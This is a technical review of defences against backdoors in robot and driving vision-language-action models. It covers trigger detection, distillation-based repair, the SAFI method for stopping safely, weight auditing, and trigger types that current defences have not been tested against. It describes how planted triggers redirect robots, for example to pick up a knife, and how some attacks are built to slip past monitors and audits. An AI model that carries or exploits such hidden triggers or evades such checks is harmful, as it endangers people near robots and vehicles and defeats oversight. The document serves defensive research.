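The TMT team also tested their method on a WidowX arm running π0.5 with a GoBA backdoor. The trigger was an aubergine, which in one demonstration made the arm pick up a knife instead of a carrot. The detectors were trained on two pick-and-place tasks and tested on two others, with 30 runs per task. TMT detected every triggered run and raised no false alarms.

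The percentages reported for the other detectors fit 60 clean runs, and presumably there were 60 triggered ones too. Zero errors in 60 runs can't rule out a true error rate p of up to about 5%, since the 95% upper bound satisfies

$$(1-p)^{60}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 4.9\%$$

At that rate, a robot that does 100 jobs a day would stop for no reason about five times a day, and TMT would miss one triggered run in 20.

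The real-robot test may also have been easy. RND, a much simpler detector that used only the robot's own state and no images, scored just as well there, but in the simulated GoBA test it detected 0.6% of triggered runs and raised false alarms in 37% of clean ones. Perhaps the real arm's triggered movements were so different from its normal ones that almost any monitor would have detected them.

### Repairing the model with its own good behaviour

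The *TMT* paper also describes a way to remove a backdoor once somebody has found the trigger. A frozen copy of the backdoored model acts as a teacher. It controls a robot in a scene without the trigger, where it behaves normally, while a second scene with the trigger repeats exactly the same movements. This produces pairs of images, o without the trigger and õ with it, for the same instruction u. A student copy then learns to minimise

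$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\pi_\psi(o,u)-\pi(o,u)\|^2+\|\pi_\psi(\tilde o,u)-\pi(o,u)\|^2\Big]$$

where π is the teacher and π_ψ is the student. Both terms have the same target, the teacher's command for the clean image, so the student learns to act as if the trigger weren't there.

This defence uses paired images to train the model to ignore the trigger, whereas Ni and colleagues and the *BEAT* team used them to make a model respond only to the trigger.

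In preliminary simulated tests, the repair raised task success with the trigger in view from almost zero to between 92 and 96% for BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA. Success without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. It is the most complete repair reported for these attacks, but it requires images that show the trigger, which an owner can't produce without knowing what the trigger is. The tests also don't show whether removing one backdoor would affect another in the same model.

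### Holding on or letting go

An alarm is useful only if the robot responds to it sensibly. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) examines what happens when a robot has to abandon a task while holding something.

Researchers let one model begin a forbidden task in simulation, then handed control to a version retrained not to do it. Some retrained versions refused to turn on a stove when they started from the beginning, but turned it on almost every time when they took over partway through. Others left a bottle off the rack, as intended, but dropped it. A test that only checks whether the forbidden task was completed would count the dropped bottle as a success for the retraining.

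Their method, SAFI, teaches the model to freeze and keep its grip. They took demonstrations of the forbidden task and replaced every command in a chunk of K commands with

$$(p_k,\ r_k,\ g_k)\ \longrightarrow\ (0,\ 0,\ g_1),\qquad k=1,\dots,K$$

The gripper neither moves nor rotates, and it stays open or closed as it was at the start of the chunk. DropVLA instead leaves the movement unchanged and opens the gripper. The model trains on these examples together with ordinary demonstrations of the tasks it should still be able to do.

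The researchers tested SAFI on a GoBA backdoor in OpenVLA-OFT. Each takeover happened either when the gripper first touched the toxic box or shortly before the attack would have succeeded. The percentages are consistent with 40 takeovers per method.

| Model that took over | Completed the attack | Dropped or disturbed something |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired backdoored model | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Trained to move away from the attack demonstrations | 0% | 40.0% |
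| SAFI | 0% | 0% |

The middle row shows that attack success can mislead when it is the only measure. That model never completed the attack, but it caused slightly more accidents than the unrepaired one. SAFI caused none, although zero in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. It also completed 96% of ordinary tasks, compared with 91% for the backdoored model.

SAFI doesn't detect attacks. It trains on the poisoned demonstrations, so the owner has to find those first. All the tests were in simulation. Holding on isn't always safe, for example when the arm is pressing against someone. Liu and colleagues accept that some situations call for a controlled movement, such as putting the object down.

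The grip also weakened over time in one task. When the researchers doubled the observation period, the share of runs that ended with the gripper still touching a particular bowl fell from 72.5% to 32.5%.

For a robot with a working detector, it might be better to keep the model out of the response. As a reference, the researchers used a short script that issued the same hold commands, and it kept objects closer to their starting position than SAFI did (0.6 to 2.4 centimetres away on average, against 1.5 to 4.8). The comparison favours the script because they chose tasks in which it worked. But a script has no weights in which to hide a backdoor, and an alarm from TMT could start it immediately, though nobody has tested that combination.

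### Triggers the defences haven't faced

Nearly all of these tests used a compact object as the trigger, such as a patch or a block, that was easy to separate from the task. Several of the newer attacks use other kinds of triggers.

The trigger in *State Backdoor* is the robot's starting pose, so the image contains nothing for Bera or TrustVLA to erase. TMT might detect the trigger's effect inside the model, but its team didn't test a pose. A simple precaution would be to compare the joint angles with a trusted home position before each job, though this would fail if the attacker had also changed the stored position.

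A change in an object's state, such as FlowHijack's upside-down cup, is visible but hard to remove, because painting over the trigger also removes the cup, which the robot may have to pick up. TrustVLA should stop in such a case, but that part of its design is untested. Bera's trouble with the bottle cap suggests triggers that belong in the scene will be difficult for TrustVLA too.

The slow drift in *SilentDrift* can evade speed limits and jerk detectors. Its trigger is visual, so TrustVLA could in principle find and erase the trigger if it is small enough, but none of the three defence papers includes this attack.

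Reflections like those added to driving images can cover much of the picture. TrustVLA can mask only 6% of the image, and Bera would have to reconstruct the road from whatever remained. Paired images might train the model to ignore the reflection, but only if the owner already knew about it.

### Checking where data and weights came from

Bera, TrustVLA and TMT all start with a finished model that may already contain a backdoor. Checking where a model's data and weights came from could stop some backdoors earlier, but this approach has had little testing on robot models.

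A digital signature or a checksum can confirm that a downloaded file is the one its publisher released. This would stop someone from swapping the file in transit, but a dishonest publisher can still sign a backdoored model. Most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker is the publisher, the trainer or a data contributor.

An owner who has the clean model from which a checkpoint was made can compare the two. *TrustVLA* tests one such method, called ΔW auditing, which ranks the parts of the model by how much their weights have changed and resets the 20% that changed most. It had almost no effect against BadVLA, where the task success rate with the trigger present stayed between 0 and 0.4%. Results against INFUSE varied widely.

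| LIBERO suite | Success with the trigger, after auditing INFUSE |
|---|---|
| Spatial | 77.2% |
| Object | 61.4% |
| Long tasks | 15.0% |
| Goal | 1.0% |

The method's weakness is that legitimate fine-tuning also changes weights, so the parts that changed most don't necessarily hold the backdoor. An attacker can hide small changes among the large ones that every fine-tuned model contains.

Once an owner finds a backdoor, records of who contributed each demonstration would help them trace it and remove everything from the same source. But the records can't show that a trusted contributor's data are clean. For a small dataset, watching all the recordings is probably a better check.

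*ATAAT* recommends another check, which tests whether different training examples change the weights in consistent directions. In its tests of an adapted version of BadVLA, poisoned and clean examples clearly conflicted, with a cosine similarity of about −0.4. But the paper's own attack is designed to keep the similarity near zero, so it would probably pass this check.

### Few defences for driving models

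Ni and colleagues' experiment with further training is still the main test of a defence on a driving VLM. Chen, Feng and colleagues also tried the two training defences described earlier, but on much simpler simulated drivers that didn't process images.

The papers on Bera, TrustVLA, TMT and SAFI contain no driving tests. In principle, an engineer could monitor a driving VLM's internal activity much as they would a robot's. Calibration would be harder, because a robot arm may see the same table all day, while a car meets changing streets, weather and traffic. Even on simulated tabletop tasks, TMT raised false alarms in 8.6% of clean runs when the tasks were new and the model had the GoBA backdoor.

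Responding to an alarm is also harder in a car. If TrustVLA's search took 0.4 seconds, as it apparently did in the robot simulations, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 6 metres before it received a repaired image. A robot arm can usually stop while someone investigates, but a car that stops suddenly on a motorway creates a new hazard. It would need a separate driving system, free of the same backdoor, that could take over and pull in safely.
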